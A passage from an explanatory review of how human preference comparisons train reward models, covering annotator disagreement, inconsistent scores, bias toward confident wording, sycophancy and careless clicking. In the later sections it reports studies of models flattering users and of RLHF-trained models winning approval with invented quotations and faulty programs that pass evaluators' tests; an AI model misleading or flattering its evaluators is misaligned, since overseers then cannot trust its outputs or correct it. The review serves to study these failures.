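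Discarding undecided pairs is sensible when the responses are practically the same. But if people can't decide because two values conflict, discarding the pairs removes the cases where the developer most needs to know what people think. Liu and colleagues doubt that one reward model can capture such varied preferences. In early tests, which they call under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

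### More rules or recorded reasons

A more detailed rule could settle the résumé case: "If the user has said he wants to deceive an employer, don't offer to improve his application." Both annotators would then choose the question. This works when the developer has foreseen the case and decided what the model should do. But Buyl and colleagues point out that making principles more specific reduces conflicts between them and leaves more pairs that no principle covers. Adding principles fills those gaps but creates new conflicts.

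To write the right rule, the developer has to know why annotators disagree. Judges publish their reasons, which a higher court can review, but annotators record only which output they chose. If the first annotator had written "this could help him lie" and the second "it only offers honest help", the developer could see what the rule had left open.

Recording reasons for every pair is slow, but at the speeds in *PERSONAJUDGE*, recording them for one pair in ten would increase annotation time by only about half. A sample that size could reveal the common sources of disagreement. Training on reasons is less promising so far, since adding written explanations didn't make NVIDIA's reward models more accurate. People may also give a respectable reason for a choice they made on instinct.

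### One majority or several groups

Most projects reduce several judgements to one majority choice. If six people out of ten prefer a short answer, the reward model learns "short is better", just as it would if all ten did. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models show the same certainty on new pairs. A model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, and 1.34 apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. For pairs that most annotators considered tied, the gap was only 0.86.

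They therefore trained reward models that predict how much people will differ, as well as what they will prefer on average. Each answer gets a mean and a variance, and the spread of the difference follows the same formula as in Thurstone's law. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, up to 1.5 either way as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Suppose answer A is ahead by 0.3 on average in two pairs, but people's opinions vary far more in the second:

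| Predicted judgement | Standard deviation 0.4 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0.1% | 27% |
| A slightly better | 31% | 19% |
| Tie | 67% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 16% |
| B much better | Under 0.1% | 18% |

A standard reward model that returned only the 0.3 would not distinguish the first pair, where either answer would satisfy most people, from the second, where either would strongly displease a sizeable group.

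The new reward models predicted individual preferences about as well as the standard ones. They were slightly better at identifying pairs on which people strongly disagreed, with an AUC of 0.58–0.65, compared with 0.40–0.49 for standard models and 0.5 for random guessing. Predicting how much people disagree also doesn't identify who prefers which answer.

AI judges have the same problem as standard reward models. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether the model should refuse, an AI judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model told to refuse whenever a request is in doubt would lose most of these comparisons for following its developer's instructions.

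To learn what different groups want, researchers need many people to judge the same material. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer, but each person makes a mistake 10% of the time. Three annotators will split two to one on 27% of pairs. Ten annotators will split six to four or five to five on only about 1%, so a close vote among ten is good evidence of something other than occasional mistakes.

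*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a public dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. About two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. Many comparisons come from the same people, which helps researchers study individual preferences.

The researchers also generated answers designed to differ from one another. Ordinary samples from a language model tend to be alike, so even in a diverse group, people who want something different may never see it. The researchers found that using more varied answers made varied preferences easier to learn.

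How a developer should respond to differences between groups depends on what the groups differ about. A model can give short answers to people who like them and long ones to everyone else. If a prompt is unclear, it can ask what the user means. Harmlessness is harder to adapt to the user, because the person asking may not be the one who gets hurt. The man with the résumé would probably prefer a model that helped him lie, but much of the harm would fall on his future clients. The developer has to choose one policy for such requests, and a majority vote among annotators is only one way to choose it.

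## Where comparing outputs becomes unreliable

Annotators may disagree because they want different things, but one person's judgments can also be inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a direct test of this. Participants built a profile of themselves from their ChatGPT history. They then saw pairs of answers to questions they had really asked and chose the answer they would rather receive. One answer in each pair was written with access to nine remembered facts about them, and the other without.

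Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| Original preference | Comparisons repeated | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the other 32% may have been ties rather than reversals, because participants could also say the answers were about the same. Ties made up 18% of the study's judgements, so someone who answered at random the second time would have picked their earlier favourite about 41% of the time. With so few comparisons, the gap between slight and strong preferences could be chance, but it fits the results from Microsoft and Meta, where people also agreed more when one of them had a strong preference.

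Unstable choices limit how accurate a reward model can be. Someone who repeats 68% of her choices follows her usual preference about 80% of the time, ignoring ties, by the same calculation as for agreement between WebGPT's annotators. Even a reward model that always predicted each annotator's usual preference would match only about 80% of individual choices, or 85% of the strong ones. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, about two-thirds of the way from chance (50%) to the 85% limit.

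The researchers trained and tested only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs where people had preferred one answer. This makes the data more consistent, but it discards more than half of the preferences, including the close calls, which become more common when a model's answers are all decent.

### Scores for the same thing

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some annotations don't express a preference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and may give a different answer months later.

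The researchers looked for this in two existing datasets where people gave scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, annotators scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers used software to find similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs of scores were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. The PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt really was more harmful.

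On the three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, people's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. In PRISM, one person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100. She probably had no view on how good the answer was, but she had to give a number.

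The four unequal pairs are more relevant to ranking. People's scores often moved up and down the scale, but they scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in only 7.9% of cases. Comparisons may therefore be steadier than scores when the difference is clear, as Thurstone's law would predict if an annotator's mood affects both items alike. These data can't confirm this, because nobody compared the items directly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two actual outputs is sometimes a more direct task than answering a survey about abstract preferences.

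In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. But part of the difference could be a ceiling effect. An annotator who scores almost every prompt 95 or more will rarely differ from herself by 15 points, so she counts as consistent even if she pays little attention. PluriHarms leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

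### Confident wording

Annotators can also be consistent but wrong if they all respond to the same superficial feature. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third scored how assertive it sounded. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

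Crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers marked fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. An annotator with the same bias might trust "Take two a day with food" more than "I don't think you should take these, but I'm not certain".

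Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't prove that confident wording raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. The evidence about missed errors is stronger because the researchers had checked the facts.

In an earlier part of the study, some pairs included an answer written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Workers still marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first, which then affects how they judge each type of error.

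When annotation is aimed at one principle, this is a problem because a developer can ask only about accuracy and still get judgments that partly reflect relevance or tone. The workers in this study marked errors and gave scores instead of ranking, but they always had two answers in view, so seeing a second answer didn't remove the bias.

### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also win by telling the user what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and the paper used the results to calculate how much each feature affected people's choices.

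No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that mattered most. Truthfulness also helped, so an answer could gain from correcting the user or from agreeing with them.

The researchers then tested cases where an answer can't both be accurate and agree with the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. Five crowd workers, who couldn't use the internet, judged each pair of answers. One answer corrected the user and explained why he was wrong, and the other agreed with him convincingly. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

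The test was demanding because the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. But the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, which should have made corrections easier for them to accept.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 did worse. It scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but the sycophantic answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. So a true answer may score lower partly because it is short.

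A good answer sometimes agrees with the user, however, such as when he says that taking leftover antibiotics is a bad idea. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used an AI model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgments matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

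They applied it to Anthropic's data, the Community Alignment dataset, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
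| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people have a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with the user. When the two answers in Anthropic's data differed in how much they agreed, people chose the one that agreed more 59% of the time. Much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims, so the 2023 analysis probably overstated the problem by treating all agreement alike.

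The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying because people preferred agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. This may be because visitors judge answers to their own prompts, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the person judging it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise suggest that the annotator's role matters, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. A developer worried about sycophancy could test the effect of the role by having one person write each prompt and another compare the answers.

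### Persuasive answers and a time limit

If annotators don't have time to check an answer, they have to rely on how convincing it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers under these conditions. In one task, a model answered a question about a story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests.

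The researchers trained the models with two kinds of reward for the stories and one for programming, then compared people's judgements before and after training:

| Task | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
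| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. On the stories, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Others were hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on those tests instead of following the logic.

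The story task was close to impossible in the three minutes allowed. The average story had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so finishing it in time would take about five times normal reading speed. Even before the training, people were wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers. They used the full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so neither group was being lazy.

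Later work casts doubt on the claim that ordinary preference training made the models misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories very short during training. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. When neither model has enough information to identify the right answer, the model being trained can improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

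Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the stories with the Chatbot Arena reward, but used complete stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately and that this reflected how people judge answers in practice. The new experiment covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators.

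The human results still show that people who are short of time accept invented evidence, but they give less support to the claim that a normal training process will teach models to invent it. Wen and colleagues also had people judge one output at a time, so they didn't test ranking. People might have noticed a mistake if they had seen a correct answer next to the wrong one, but if both were wrong, they would probably have preferred the more persuasive one.

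References made WebGPT's comparisons easier, but an annotator who has no time to open the source can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Adding references could even make her more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Careless comparisons

The ease of ranking also makes careless work hard to detect. If an annotator writes two words instead of an answer about the sore throat, anyone who reads them can see the problem. If she picks one of two answers without reading either, her click looks the same as a careful annotator's, and she will choose the better answer half the time. Writers can also hide a lack of effort, for example by pasting in a chatbot's answer, but an annotator who clicks at random doesn't have to do anything extra to hide it.

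Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many comparisons a developer must check to catch this. They assume that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If an expert judges the same pairs, the two should agree at the following rate:

agreement with expert = 1/2 + cη/2

Here, c measures how strongly careful annotators and experts favour the same answers. If a fully careful annotator would agree with the expert 75% of the time, c is 0.5. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would still agree with the expert 70% of the time. Telling 70% from 75% takes many checks.

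The researchers calculated the minimum number of checks needed to tell careful annotators from careless ones on four real datasets. They assumed an ideal checker who knows what share of people prefer each answer. Three of the datasets required about 100 to 500 checks per person. The fourth required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator makes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them, and the developer could just as well hire the expert to annotate.

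Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice without telling them. If a careful annotator changes her choice a fraction δ/2 of the time, the expected agreement is

agreement with herself = 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

This works better than checking against an expert when 1 − δ is larger than c, so it depends on how stable careful choices are. The following calculations allow a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a careful annotator and a 5% chance of missing a careless one:

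| Check | Careful on every pair | Guesses on 20% of pairs | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against an expert, c = 0.5 | 75% | 70% | About 860 |
| Against herself, if careful people repeat 95% of choices | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Against herself, if careful people repeat 68% of choices | 68% | 64% | About 1,900 |

The researchers expect careful annotators to be consistent, and hidden repeats save a lot of work if they are. But the last row uses the repeat rate from the memory study, and at that rate the saving disappears. People choosing between two personalised answers may be less consistent than people checking facts, so a developer should measure the repeat rate on the task at hand. Repeating pairs with a clear winner would also help, because a changed choice is more suspicious there.

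Showing an annotator the same pair of answers twice detects random choices, but not a bad rule applied consistently, such as always picking the longer answer. It also misses an annotator who always clicks on the left, unless the developer swaps the answers the second time.

Random choices waste money even when they cancel out in training. If WebGPT's annotators had guessed on a fifth of their pairs, each label would have provided over a third less information.

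Liu and colleagues also analysed how to use these checks to set pay. They compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the measured agreement rate, and calculated how much worse each is for the developer than being able to observe effort directly. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for rising pay, so four times as many checks would cut it to a little under half with the bonus and to a quarter with rising pay. They derived this result mathematically rather than from a trial with real annotators, who might respond to pay for consistency by adopting a simple rule such as choosing the longer answer.

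### Marking what is wrong

Simple comparisons of long answers yield little information for the time spent, because an annotator may read for several minutes to make one choice. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* tested a way to collect more information from that reading. Four annotators compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions about documents, marked the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list.

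The Llama model that had written the answers then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from the start of each answer to the end. Each rewrite gave a new training pair, with the new version preferred to the previous one. Annotators disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average, so two answers produced about 9.4 new pairs in addition to the original comparison.

| | Plain comparison | With marked passages and reasons |
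|---|---|---|
| Time for two answers | 419 seconds | 455 seconds |
| Training pairs | 1 | About 10.4 |
| Time per training pair | 419 seconds | About 44 seconds |

Marking took only 9% longer, presumably because annotators had already noticed what they disliked while deciding which answer was better. But the tenfold gain in pairs greatly exaggerates the benefit. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and had people compare the results, which they expressed as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a higher rating means more expected wins:

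| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Fully corrected answers, for imitation | 1377 |
| Plain comparisons | 1465 |
| Original answer against fully corrected answer | 1612 |
| Step-by-step corrections, same number of pairs | 1620 |
| Step-by-step corrections, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

Almost all of the improvement came from replacing plain comparisons with corrected answers. Using every correction instead of a sample added only 14 points, well within the margin of error. The 169-point advantage over plain comparisons means winning about 73% of the time. But with only 263 human judgements across all the models, the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of about 51% to 81%.

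Imitating the corrected answers didn't help the model, although they were better than the originals. It improved when it trained on the corrected and original versions together, so in this case the contrast was more useful than a good example alone.

The study doesn't show that marking passages made annotators' comparisons more accurate. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa = 0.47) and hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. They may still have agreed about the passages, since nobody had to mark every fault and one annotator might have accepted another's criticism if she had seen it. The researchers trained only a small model, and they say it is unknown whether the method would improve the strongest models.

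### Reasons, smaller tasks and better judges

Written reasons didn't make NVIDIA's reward models more accurate. The text-span study used them more directly, to guide a model's rewrites, but it didn't test whether the marked passages alone would have been enough. Ticking a box is much quicker than explaining one's reasoning aloud, as the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* did.

Splitting a task can save hours of reading, as it did with OpenAI's book summaries. But a summary can be accurate for every passage and still miss what matters to the whole plot, so someone also has to judge how the parts fit together. OpenAI's timings don't show whether splitting the work reduced wrong judgements.

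AI-written critiques could point an annotator to an invented quotation or a missing test. Wen and colleagues list critiques, AI-generated tests, and debates between models as possible aids, but note that researchers have mostly not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Combining people with AI worked best for Skywork-Reward-V2, but only as measured by a standard that people had set with the help of AI tools.

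An aid that catches one kind of error may miss another. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's mistakes. Developers should therefore test critiques and other aids on mistakes that ordinary annotators missed, not just on obvious or planted ones.

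Using experts is the most obvious remedy, but experts still need time and a clear standard. The Python programmers accepted 48% of the trained model's faulty programs even though they could run them. The professionals who compared work for GDPval often disagreed, even though they took their time. Expert review is probably most useful for answers that are wrong but look right. Those answers are hard to find because ordinary annotators may not flag them as doubtful. After the story models were trained, more people were completely confident that a wrong answer was correct.
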